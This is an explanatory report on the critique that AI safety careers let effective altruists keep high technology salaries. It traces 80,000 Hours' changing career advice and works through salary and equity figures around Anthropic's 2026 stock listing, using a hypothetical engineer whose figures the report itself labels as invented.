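# AI safety careers as a way for altruists to keep high-paying technology jobs

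## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose the causes, careers and donations expected to do the most good. It was first known mainly for supporting charities that fight global poverty. Many of its members now prioritize AI safety, meaning research, engineering and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Critics have said since at least 2015 that this newer priority suits members who work in technology. They argue that an engineer who wants to help the world's poorest people can donate much of her salary or leave engineering to work for a charity, while one who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe can stay in the technology industry, keep earning its salaries and count the job itself as doing good.

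That remark combines two claims. The practical claim is that a technologist can do a lot of good through AI safety while keeping technology-industry pay. The explanatory claim is that technologists came to rank AI risk so highly partly because this arrangement is convenient. Evidence about salaries, vacancies and results is relevant to the practical claim. The explanatory claim is about the causes of a belief, which are much harder to observe.

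### How effective altruists came to rank AI risk

The movement's intellectual starting point is a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He reasoned that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up money and comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs in 2007 to launch GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least 10% of their income. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt recounts in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that MacAskill, Ord and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2012.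 The centre took in Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers.

Effective altruists compare whole causes as well as charities. They usually ask how large a problem is, how little attention it already gets, and how much an extra dollar or an extra worker would help. Behind these questions stands the idea of expected value: multiply the good an outcome would do by the probability of bringing it about. Suppose that $1 million spent on malaria nets reliably saves 200 lives. The same sum spent on preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people matches this if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one in 40 million. Count a trillion people who might live later, and one in five billion is enough. (These figures are invented, and so are the engineer's below.)

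At a 2015 conference, the journalist Dylan Matthews encountered a far more extreme version of this calculation. In a passage that Philanthropy Daily (2015) reprinted, he explained how a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh preventing the genocide of a billion people. The arithmetic is sound, but the probability is the weak point, because nobody can measure whether a research grant changed the odds of extinction by one in five billion or not at all.

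Two related schools of thought applied this reasoning to AI. Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future deserve very great weight. Rationalism here means an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority area, and 80,000 Hours declared extinction-level risk from AI the world's most pressing problem.

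Weiss-Blatt disputes that the movement's leaders changed their minds in 2016. In her Techdirt article, she draws on old forum posts to argue that they cared most about extinction risk from the start and used poverty to attract recruits. MacAskill, for example, wrote in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs global poverty if one takes the arguments about it seriously. The posts show that several prominent members thought AI made a poor public face for the movement. They are weaker evidence of a plan to deceive, because some of the same people said these things on public forums. Her chronology also has an implication for the explanatory claim that she does not discuss. If the founders already ranked extinction risk first in 2012, well-paid safety jobs at today's AI companies did not persuade them, though such jobs might have helped persuade people who joined later. The movement's own 2017 survey,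 which she cites, found that newcomers typically began with poverty and took up other causes afterwards.

### Four options for one engineer

The critics' remark covers several quite different jobs, and it helps to follow one person through them. Dana is a software engineer at a large technology company. Her total compensation (salary, bonus and the yearly value of her company stock) is $400,000, of which $140,000 is equity, or stock given as pay. Employees normally come to own their equity over a set period, under a timetable called a vesting schedule. Dana's grant was worth $560,000 over four years, so if she leaves after two she keeps half the shares and loses the rest. The shares' value to her depends on their price when she sells, and at a company without a stock-market listing she may have few chances to sell. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, mentions a former employee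 of the AI company Anthropic who told his interviewer he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity and then resigned before he received any.

Dana has become worried about AI. She could keep her job and donate, say, $80,000 a year to organisations that work on AI safety. Choosing or keeping a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income is called earning to give. The practice long predates concern about AI, and it suits any cause that needs money. The Daily Herald profiled a man named Ottens who competed for the most stressful job he could stand, because stressful jobs usually paid more and he could then donate more to reduce animal suffering. He and his wife own no fancy car and take no expensive holidays.

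Or she could take a safety role at a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. There she might build tests that show whether a new model will help someone break into a hospital's computers. This is direct work, meaning that she does good through the job itself and doesn't need to donate. She may also earn more than she does now.

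The same company might instead hire her for a non-safety role, such as making its models train faster or running its billing system. Her pay and equity could be much the same, but the case for doing good is weaker and rests on her donations or any influence over her employer. If she makes the models more capable, she may also hasten the danger that worries her.

Finally, she could take a safety job at a nonprofit, a university or a government body for perhaps $160,000. The pay she gives up is the difference between what her best alternative would pay and what the job she takes pays. If her best alternative is her present job, she gives up $240,000 a year. If it is a $600,000 offer from a frontier AI company, she gives up $440,000.

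The practical claim is most attractive for the safety role at a frontier company, where Dana gives up nothing and does good through the work itself. Earning to give also lets her stay in technology, but it costs her $80,000 a year, and donating only $2,000 would hardly count as earning to give. The nonprofit job may do as much good as any of the others, but it would not let her keep technology pay.

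### Why one claim can be true without the other

Suppose Dana had first become worried about AI as a philosophy student, when she expected to live on an academic salary. She later learned to program and got a $600,000 job on a frontier company's safety team, where she does useful work. The practical claim holds in her case because she does earn a high salary, but the explanatory claim fails because the pay had no part in forming her belief.

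In another case, she starts as the engineer on $400,000, uneasy about how little she does for other people. She hears one talk about malaria, where the speaker asks for a large share of her income, and another about AI, where the speaker asks for her skills. She finds the second more convincing, partly because she would like it to be true, which is motivated reasoning. She applies to every safety team she can find, and all of them turn her down. This time the explanatory claim holds, because convenience shaped her belief, but the practical claim fails, because she can't get a safety job. The practical claim would also fail if a team hired her but its work made no difference to the risk.

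In neither story does Dana's history settle whether AI is dangerous. People reach true conclusions for poor reasons all the time.

### From a conference at Google to a stock-market listing

Later critics repeat a line from Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews's report on that summer's EA Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. He credited the movement with saving lives, but found it "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and increasingly taken with ideas that "reflect the class position and interests of the movement's members". Acknowledging that he risked overgeneralising, he wrote that the computer science graduates had convinced one another that the best way to save the world is "to do computer science research". Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding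 error" by comparison. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), citing his report, noted that the most hyped event was a panel on AI risk whose speakers included Elon Musk.

This is a version of the explanatory claim. Matthews asserted that who the members were helped determine what they believed, and elsewhere in the report he traced the "AI obsession" to intellectual blinders that came with the movement's lopsided membership. He at most implied that money was a motive. "Interests" can mean wages, but it can equally mean professional pride or the pleasure of being told one's favourite subject is the most important. His sentence about research fits a badly paid mathematician at a small institute as well as it fits an engineer at Google. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply from inside the movement, granted that members should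 take his criticisms seriously but disputed that they had lost sight of their mission.

The charge about comfortable jobs appears more plainly in 2017. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, asked people on social media what they would magically change about effective altruism. He posted the anonymous answers on the movement's main web forum. One respondent found it "convenient" that a movement popular with Silicon Valley professionals thought computers were among humanity's biggest problems, and even more convenient that people could apparently solve that problem by "getting comfortable professional jobs in Silicon Valley and donating some of the money". The respondent suspected that if the fashionable jobs were in potato farming, some effective altruists would be warning of a threat from tubers.

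The potato joke is the clearest version of the explanatory claim, because it implies that if a different trade paid well, the feared catastrophe would be different too. The respondent said this was obviously not the whole story and granted that the arguments for AI risk were not transparently wrong. The practical half of the comment is about earning to give, Dana's first option, and doesn't mention jobs in AI safety. This weakens the link to AI, since a programmer can donate their salary to any cause, a point made in one reply printed with the comment.

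The comment needs some care as a source. In *Anonymous EA comments*, Bensinger warned that he could not verify most respondents' identities, that several submissions might come from one person, and that he had paraphrased many of them. The comment records that somebody familiar with the movement found the fit suspicious, but how many others agreed is unknown.

Mollie Gleiberman, whose dissertation Weiss-Blatt quotes at length in Techdirt, makes a related charge about donations. Gleiberman argues that the movement's inner circle gives money to other effective altruists, often already privileged students at elite universities. On this account, effective altruists have a financial interest in grants as well as salaries. Like Matthews, Gleiberman identifies who benefits, but that alone does not show that the benefit produced the belief.

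Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), criticised effective altruism's approach to AI safety in a 2022 essay for Wired. She made a fuller case in a later paper with the philosopher Émile P. Torres, which DAIR presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They also argue that companies use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

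Their argument is about institutions, not engineers' salaries, but it has severe consequences for Dana. If safety talk mainly shields a company from scrutiny, then a safety role at that company does little good or even some harm, and the practical claim fails however well the job pays. Whether it fails depends on what safety teams actually achieve, and we can't learn that from a history of the ideas, even a correct one.

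The sums at issue in this argument became very large in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. Seven former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, as Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Its initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Mother Jones' *The Anthropic IPO was a massive wealth transfer* (2026) counts about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the workforce, who became millionaires.

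People who had joined a company to make AI safe were now rich, at least on paper, but the figure only partly supports the practical claim. It covers salespeople and recruiters as well as safety researchers. It also reflects a windfall that nobody could have counted on in 2021, and the size of that windfall changes with the share price. Nolan gives the company's market value as about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day and nearer $1 trillion nine days later.

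Much of the commentary that followed was about how people excuse wealth. The philosopher Kathleen Stock criticized utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. She wrote, with some irony, that its attraction in practice is that its followers can often persuade themselves that "self-serving actions" serve everyone. Her examples were mansions and luxury restaurants, justified as a way to draw more rich people to the cause. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, argued that effective altruism emboldens some technology figures to "rationalize their hubris and selfishness". His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur now in prison for fraud, who said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away. In December, Fortune ran a commentary by the economist Elizabeth Scharpf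 titled *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026).

These writers describe people who already hold a philosophy and then use it to feel better about money. The explanatory claim requires that the prospect of money, or of a comfortable career, helped make people believe in AI risk in the first place. Bankman-Fried is a poor example, because he earned his fortune in cryptocurrency and needed no theory about AI to justify earning it. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* comes closest to making the claim. It says a key reason for Silicon Valley's patronage is that the movement's central premise is a short step from a "moral permission structure" that celebrates wealth. This is a causal claim about belief, or at least about support, but it concerns billionaire patrons, and the article adds that it is in no way true of everyone in the movement.

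Other critics disagreed about what the new millionaires would do with their money. Two months before the listing, Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the IPO would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. Mother Jones worried instead that they would keep the money, since the company's own filing described the founders' promises to give as revocable. Both criticisms may be fair, but they can't both apply to the same money. Only the second fits the idea of altruism without sacrifice.

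The most direct testimony about motives is evidence against greed. In The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press comment, Jasmine Sun of The New York Times describes a staff less concerned with money than with what people will do if AI takes all the jobs. Her description may well be accurate, but it doesn't refute the explanatory claim, because motivated reasoning works best on sincere people. People who share the fear of AI raised a different objection, which doesn't depend on pay. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

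### What each claim predicts

Since the critics seldom say which claim they mean, it is worth setting down what the world should look like if each were true.

| | If the practical claim is true | If the explanatory claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Safety roles at frontier AI companies pay about what the same people could earn elsewhere in technology. | Concern about AI risk spreads as safety work becomes lucrative, and lags where acting on it means a pay cut. |
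| Numbers | There are enough openings for a competent engineer to have a fair chance of one. | Many technologists may hold the belief though few have the jobs, since the prospect alone can attract them. |
| Donations | Those who rely on earning to give part with large sums, and the money reaches work that reduces the risk. | Believers prefer ways of helping that cost them little, and give less than their stated views would suggest. |
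| Beliefs | No particular pattern. Any history of how people came to worry is compatible with it. | Technologists who stand to gain rate the risk higher than equally well-informed people who do not. |

Even if pay is high, vacancies are plentiful and staff are generous, the practical claim also depends on safety teams making the models less dangerous.

Matthews started from the observation that technologists are heavily represented among people who worry about AI. That fits the explanatory claim, but it also fits several other explanations. Engineers may understand the technology better. People who are already worried may go into AI to do something about it, so that the belief leads to the job. And the philosopher Theodore Lechterman suggests in The Standard that a data-driven movement appeals more easily to people who base their decisions on data, among whom he counts software developers.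 That would draw engineers to effective altruism whatever cause it ranked first, even malaria.

One would need to know when people came to their views, and what they stood to gain at the time, to tell these explanations apart. A technologist who ranked AI risk first while expecting to lose money as a result would be evidence against the explanatory claim, and one who lost interest in the subject after every safety team had turned her down would be evidence for it.

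## What have career advisers told altruists in technology to do?

80,000 Hours, effective altruism's main careers organisation, has changed its view of well-paid engineers several times. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded it in 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its staff review careers, run a job board and advise people one-to-one for free. Critics tend to assume that effective altruism approves of engineers keeping their salaries, and 80,000 Hours has published enough advice to check this.

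### From donating to direct work

In its early years, 80,000 Hours was best known for promoting earning to give. The idea suited someone like Dana, who could keep her job as long as she gave away a lot of money. MacAskill (2015), in *80,000 Hours thinks that only a small proportion of people should earn*, regretted the emphasis and accepted part of the blame for the misconception that the organisation cared mainly about earning to give. He and his colleagues had often compared a high earner who donates with a charity worker, and they hadn't pushed back when journalists wanted to focus on that. They had also once believed that a large proportion of people should earn to give. He denied that they had meant to mislead anyone.

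MacAskill asked his team what share of altruistic graduates from a good university who were willing to consider any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. He and one colleague said 15%, another said 10% and the fourth said 20%. 80,000 Hours presented this as a straw poll, and four advisers' opinions are weak evidence of what the right share is.

The figure was low mainly because effective altruist organisations generally reported a greater shortage of suitable people than of money. If a nonprofit has $160,000 set aside for an engineer and can't find a good one, Dana's donation of $80,000 changes little, but she would fill the post by taking the job herself. If the nonprofit has ten good candidates and no money, she does more by staying in her current job and donating.

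MacAskill thought the usual problem was now a shortage of people rather than money. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, intended to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. Musk and Open Philanthropy were putting millions into research on AI risk, which had been an extremely niche subject a couple of years earlier. The movement did not need many very successful earners, because each could pay several people to do direct work.

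This founder of the movement also noticed that keeping a well-paid job and donating was the comfortable choice. Many people want to do good only in ways that they enjoy or that leave their other plans alone, and for them it can be a great option. But if it attracts so many people, he reasoned, someone who is open to any career should perhaps choose a more neglected one. He suggested politics, policy, research, founding companies or charities, and working for organisations that do a lot of good. A well-paid job could still make sense for a few years, to build what 80,000 Hours calls career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that help later.

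The advice also depended on the cause. MacAskill expected people who ranked global poverty first, and who thought cash transfers among the best remedies, to put the share above 10%. Cash transfers can absorb very large donations, whereas AI safety in 2015 was a tiny field that had just gained rich donors. On his reasoning, an engineer who cared about poverty had more reason to keep her job than one who cared about AI, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics describe. OpenAI was founded that December and Anthropic in 2021, so an engineer who cared about AI had hardly any well-paid safety jobs to move into.

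Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn*, did not accept the new figure and suggested one closer to 50%, perhaps as high as 80%, though he was not confident in his answer. He argued that effective altruist organisations create so many opportunities to donate per employee that the movement needs more donors per worker. MacAskill himself thought that far too few altruistic people outside the movement considered earning to give.

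At least one prominent engineer did leave as donations became less scarce. Jeff Kaufman and his wife Julia Wise gave away an unusual amount of his Google salary, and he is still the opening example in 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*. Kaufman (2022) explained in *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* that he had rejoined Google in 2017 to earn money to donate, because he couldn't find other work that suited him. Since then the movement had gained much more funding, so his donations mattered less compared with what he could do himself. He had also long doubted work on existential risk because it was so hard to tell whether it helped, and he thought this had become easier in several areas. He left for a project to detect pandemics early, not for AI safety, but his case shows that the argument against earning to give could persuade a committed donor to leave a technology company.

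### Direct work with a technology salary

Once AI companies with safety teams began hiring, altruists in technology no longer had to leave the industry to do direct work. *Software engineering*, an extract from an 80,000 Hours career review addressed to committed effective altruists, is the nearest thing to an official statement of this claim. The reviewer rejects the belief that effective organisations pay far less than top companies, and argues that even an engineer with a seven-figure income could do more good through direct work.

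The argument depends on the size of the organisations' budgets. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a systems researcher could easily make the company at least 10% more efficient. If the company's annual budget were $50 million, that would be worth $5 million a year, more than nearly any engineer could donate. But making an AI company more efficient may also help it build more capable models sooner, and 80,000 Hours later warned people against work that makes training large models more efficient.

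EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Software engineering* reports that the full review rated the career only "sometimes recommended". The review described direct work on AI safety, or at another highly effective organisation, as the most promising route and probably more valuable than earning to give. This gives little support to an engineer who keeps writing software for an ordinary technology company, however well it pays.

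80,000 Hours had ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016, but it kept researching careers in many other causes. It changed this approach in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do almost all intellectual tasks better than people. The staff thought AI companies could plausibly build one by 2030, while laws and norms were still unsettled, and decided that they lacked the capacity to cover AI safety well unless they put it first. In early 2026 they replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade". They now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but give neither period a probability above one half.

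80,000 Hours planned little or no new research into careers outside AI and set a higher bar for listing other jobs, though it kept its old articles online. A technologist who cares most about malaria can still read those articles, or go to the other careers organisations that 80,000 Hours recommended in its announcement. One who cares about AI gets new research, more introductions to employers and more of the advisers' time. The decision therefore favoured the cause in which technology companies offer some of the jobs. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours did not present this as a route to high pay, and it gave working at an AI company as an example of a job where a person can do a lot of harm by accident.

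### The review of jobs at AI companies

The advice closest to Dana's choice is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The organisation's recommendation in every version has been "it's complicated", but the details have changed a good deal. The May 2024 version, titled *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, was almost identical to the first, from June 2023. 80,000 Hours rewrote the article substantially in August 2024 and made only light edits between then and September 2026.

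| | June 2023 | August 2024, and still in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages in the summary | Potential to reduce risk; career capital; a chance to shape the company's approach | Potential to reduce risk; career capital; high pay and prestige |
| Drawbacks in the summary | Hard to get in; may contribute to harmful systems; stress | May contribute to harmful systems or speed them up; financial and social incentives may distort thinking about risk; stress |
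| Work that makes models more capable | Probably harmful on the whole, but many roles, especially junior ones, are harmless or even useful | To be avoided in most cases, unless one has great trust in the company |
| Other jobs that call for caution | Marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | These and also product, design, communications, sales, HR and operations |

The later version is much stricter about ordinary jobs. In 2023, 80,000 Hours guessed that it was right to sometimes recommend jobs that might harmfully advance AI, but said it could easily change its mind. A year later, it held that the great majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer, and it advised people to avoid them unless they "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good. Dana would have needed that level of trust under either version to take a job making training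 faster, but only the later version clearly applies the same condition to a job running the billing system.

80,000 Hours recommends a fairly specific set of roles at AI companies: safety research and engineering, some research and advocacy on AI governance, writing and carrying out the company's rules for releasing models safely, and information security, such as stopping thieves from copying a model. It argues that people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer is making matters worse overall. It also warns that companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for safety ones, so an engineer who follows its advice could still end up in a job it would tell her to avoid.

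80,000 Hours' summary lists high pay as both an advantage and a disadvantage. It describes the jobs as "highly compensated and prestigious", and the main text mentions that an employee could donate a lot, but mostly the main text treats high pay as a problem. Some people find it so hard to give up a large salary that they stay longer than they think they should, which 80,000 Hours calls "golden handcuffs". Vesting makes leaving even harder in the first few years. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. A former employee who still owns stock may worry later employers that need to be independent, such as governments.

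The advisers ask people to keep savings and friends outside the company, and to be ready to quit. The 2023 version had already advised people who are unusually sensitive to incentives against working at AI companies, and suggested saving six to twelve months' expenses. The 2024 version moved the subject into the summary, where it was harder to miss. The advisers thus regarded motivated reasoning as a danger for people who already had these jobs, but they did not discuss whether the prospect of such jobs had led anyone to worry about AI in the first place.

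80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, who wrote an article it cites on what AI companies can do, co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns stock in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The May 2024 version of the advice mentioned the funding but not the marriage. None of this shows that the connection influenced the advice, and the rewrite that disclosed the marriage also made the advice less favourable to most jobs at these companies.

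### The experts behind the advice

The review draws on three surveys. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* sets out the first in full. The staff chose 22 people they considered well informed and knew held different views, and asked them whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to roles that also make AI more capable. Eleven answered, all anonymously.

The respondents disagreed sharply. By a rough count, three came close to telling readers to keep out of such work. One compared the AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards the Earth in the hope of a profit. Three others were fairly relaxed about it, at least for junior staff. One of these noted that about 6,000 authors had attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would hardly speed up the field but might learn a lot that was useful for safety.

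The remaining five thought the answer depended on the work, the person or the company. One suggested, as a rough standard, that a capabilities job was justified if the employee could lower her company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it by about one percentage point. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

None of the eleven respondents gave the salary as a reason for taking such a job. In one respondent's experience, people at these companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that making AI safe will be fairly easy, probably in large part because of motivated reasoning and a wish to fit in. The same person warned that someone can stay in a comfortable role, keep getting promoted and never quite get round to working on safety. Another advised against getting into a financial position that makes it hard to leave.

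80,000 Hours used the answers to write its review, and some passages repeat them nearly word for word. Its original list of technical work to avoid, such as better model architectures and hardware for training very large models, closely follows one respondent's list. The advice on staying ready to leave comes from another respondent, who thought effective altruists worried too much about speeding up AI.

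The survey is useful mainly as evidence that informed people disagreed. The organisation chose whom to invite, and half of those invited did not reply. Because the answers are anonymous, readers can't tell which respondents worked for an AI company or owned stock in one. 80,000 Hours describes the participants in the two later surveys only as people it regards as having expertise.

### A harder line in 2026

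In September 2026 the review still listed the leading companies as of summer 2024, but the organisation's advice had since changed. In an episode that autumn, Rob Wiblin, who hosts shows for 80,000 Hours, asked everyone at an AI company to reconsider whether their role was their best opportunity to do good, and to move if it wasn't. He thought that AI systems might take over AI research within a few years. Helping to make models more capable therefore looked worse to him than before, especially if it made that happen sooner, and he saw less and less need for people concerned about AI to help with purely commercial work.

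Wiblin wanted staff to organise while they still had influence, and did not tell everybody to resign. In another episode, he asked more of them to criticise their employers openly. But he also described pressuring the companies from outside, for example as an investigator or campaigner, as a legitimate and underrated career. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which advises AI company staff among others, presents two people who left OpenAI as good examples. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.

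Todd's guidance for a general audience also came out in 2026, as the book *80,000 Hours*. The organisation of the same name announced it as a completely revised edition of its career guide, with a large new section on AI. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd discussed the pros and cons of working at frontier AI companies, the state of funding, and whether to join an existing organisation or start a new one.

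Career advisers have never entirely stopped recommending earning to give. In late November 2026, days after Anthropic's stock-market listing, the article with Kaufman's story was at the top of the 80,000 Hours blog. In it, the organisation argues that earning to give should be "on the shortlist for some of our readers", a modest endorsement that applies to people better suited to a high-earning job than to working on a problem directly.

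### What Dana should do, according to her advisers

An adviser at 80,000 Hours would probably start by asking Dana what she is good at. If she could do safety or security work well, her options would include a frontier company and several employers that pay less. 80,000 Hours names government bodies such as the AI Security Institute, nonprofits that study the dangers of AI models, such as METR and Redwood Research, and university groups. It says these can be as good or better in some circumstances, with fewer of the drawbacks. It acknowledges that governments struggle to recruit because they can't match the companies' pay, but it never advises choosing a company because it pays more.

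If she lacked the skills, she could retrain through a degree or a short intensive course. She could also stay in her job for a while, since 80,000 Hours counts software engineering at a large technology firm among the ways to learn useful skills. She would keep her salary, but only while preparing for something else. If she never moved on, she would have to donate a substantial part of it for the advisers to count the job as doing good.

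Altruists can now keep more of a high salary with the advisers' approval, but far fewer jobs qualify. Under the early advice, Dana could take almost any well-paid job, but she had to give away a large share of her income. On the invented figures used so far, she would keep $320,000 of her $400,000 before tax. Under the current advice, if she were offered a $600,000 safety role, she could take it and donate nothing.

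This advice gives some support to the convenience reading. Engineers who had once been told to donate large sums could now hear that their work was the contribution, and the *Software engineering* review said that effective organisations didn't pay far less. The 2023 version of the frontier review also said that some junior jobs that made AI more capable could be worth taking, partly for the career capital, so someone who already wanted to join an AI company could find encouragement there.

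The sequence of events fits less well with the idea that the advisers mainly wanted to keep technologists comfortable. If they had, it would have been strange to abandon earning to give, which gave engineers the simplest reason to stay in their jobs. Engineers who followed it didn't have to pass an interview, retrain or decide whether their employer was dangerous. MacAskill played it down in 2015 because rich donors had arrived, at a time when few well-paid safety jobs existed. The advisers became stricter about AI companies in 2024 and again in 2026.

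A different interest, the movement's need for staff, would explain the 2015 change at least as well. A movement with billions to spend needs people who can use the money more than it needs another engineer's $80,000 in donations, and the organisation with those billions is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. That interest would favour direct work whether or not it paid well. It would also be a good reason for the advice, if the shortage of people was real.

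This advice is least helpful to an engineer who ranks AI risk first, applies for the roles the advisers approve of and doesn't get one. They would discourage her from taking most other jobs at the same companies. She can look for lower-paid safety work, or keep her current job and donate from her salary, an option the advisers played down in 2015.

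## What do AI safety jobs at the leading AI companies pay?

An engineer who takes a safety role at a frontier AI company normally gets a salary and some stock. At Anthropic, the stock has recently mattered far more than the salary. Its price rose almost fifteenfold between March 2025 and the company's listing in November 2026, which benefited billing engineers as much as safety researchers. Anthropic's published totals cover the whole workforce, so they can't show whether safety researchers get smaller initial offers than their colleagues.

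### Salary and stock

Salary figures usually come from job advertisements. California requires employers with at least 15 staff to include a pay range in their advertisements, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hire there. But the range only has to cover salary or hourly wages, so two jobs with the same advertised range can pay very different amounts. An advertisement for Dana's present job would show a range around her salary and could leave out the $140,000 a year she gets in stock.

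Anthropic has given its staff two kinds of equity, stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. An RSU is a promise of a share, which the employee receives without paying once she has met certain conditions, such as staying for a set time. If the share price falls below the exercise price, the option isn't worth using, but an RSU is still worth whatever the share sells for.

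Anthropic disclosed the totals in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, filed on 26 October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gives the main figures. On 30 June, the shares covered by outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than the options would cost to exercise. The average exercise price was $2.89. About half of that gain came from options that holders could already exercise, and the rest had not yet vested.

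Anthropic also had $23.7 billion of RSU costs not yet recorded in its accounts, which it expected to spread over about 2.1 years on average. That is about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. The average is a poor guide to a safety researcher's pay, since a few very large awards could account for much of the total. As IBTimes UK points out, the totals do not show how the equity is distributed across the workforce.

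Newer staff also received a lot of stock. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of those working there in September 2026 had joined since. After 30 June, the board approved about 91 million more RSUs worth $5.8 billion, according to Protos, a financial news site. Shared equally among 5,300 people, that would be $1.1 million each. Grants of this size help explain how nearly the whole workforce could become millionaires on paper.

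### What happened to a grant made in 2025

Suppose Dana had moved to Anthropic's safety team in March 2025 on her old terms of $260,000 a year in salary and bonus, plus RSUs worth $560,000 over four years. This example uses invented pay figures and real share prices.

That month, investors bought Anthropic stock at the equivalent of $5.61 a share, according to Protos. They paid about $56.10, but Anthropic split its stock ten for one in September 2026, so each old share became ten new ones worth a tenth as much. Dana's grant would have been about 9,980 old shares, or 99,800 new ones. Comparing the unadjusted $56.10 with the listing price would suggest that her stock had gained 48%, when it had gained nearly 1,400%. The same tenfold difference appears in the prices for the May 2026 funding round, which Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists as $589.01 and Protos as $58.90.

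On 18 November 2026, Anthropic set a price of $83 a share for its listing the next day (Anthropic, 2026), which made Dana's grant worth $8.3 million. The grant had looked like $140,000 a year in pay, and it was now worth about $2.1 million a year.

The result depends heavily on when she joined. The table shows what the same $560,000 grant would have become if she had received it at other times. The early 2024 price comes from a German article for investors. The closing price on 4 December comes from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a later article on the same site, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* gives the same figure.

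| When she received the grant | Investors' price per share, adjusted for the split | Shares for $560,000 | Value at $83 (listing price) | Value at $126 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $3.00 | 187,000 | $15.5 million | $23.5 million |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | 99,800 | $8.3 million | $12.6 million |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | 39,700 | $3.3 million | $5.0 million |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | 21,600 | $1.8 million | $2.7 million |
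| May 2026 | $58.90 | 9,500 | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |

These are the prices investors paid. Anthropic's board estimated the stock's value itself, and may have used a different price to set the number of shares each employee received. Protos calculated the board's figure for the end of September 2026, $71.43, from what the company spent on matching its employees' charitable gifts. The board had applied a discount because the shares did not yet trade on an exchange. If the board used a price below the investors' price when Dana joined, she would have received more shares for her $560,000, and the table understates her gain.

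An employee who received her grant in early 2024 ended up with almost twenty times as much as one who received a grant of the same size in May 2026. Any difference between Anthropic's offers to safety researchers and to other engineers is very likely much smaller. For the staff it had by November 2026, the date they joined probably affected their pay more than the team they chose.

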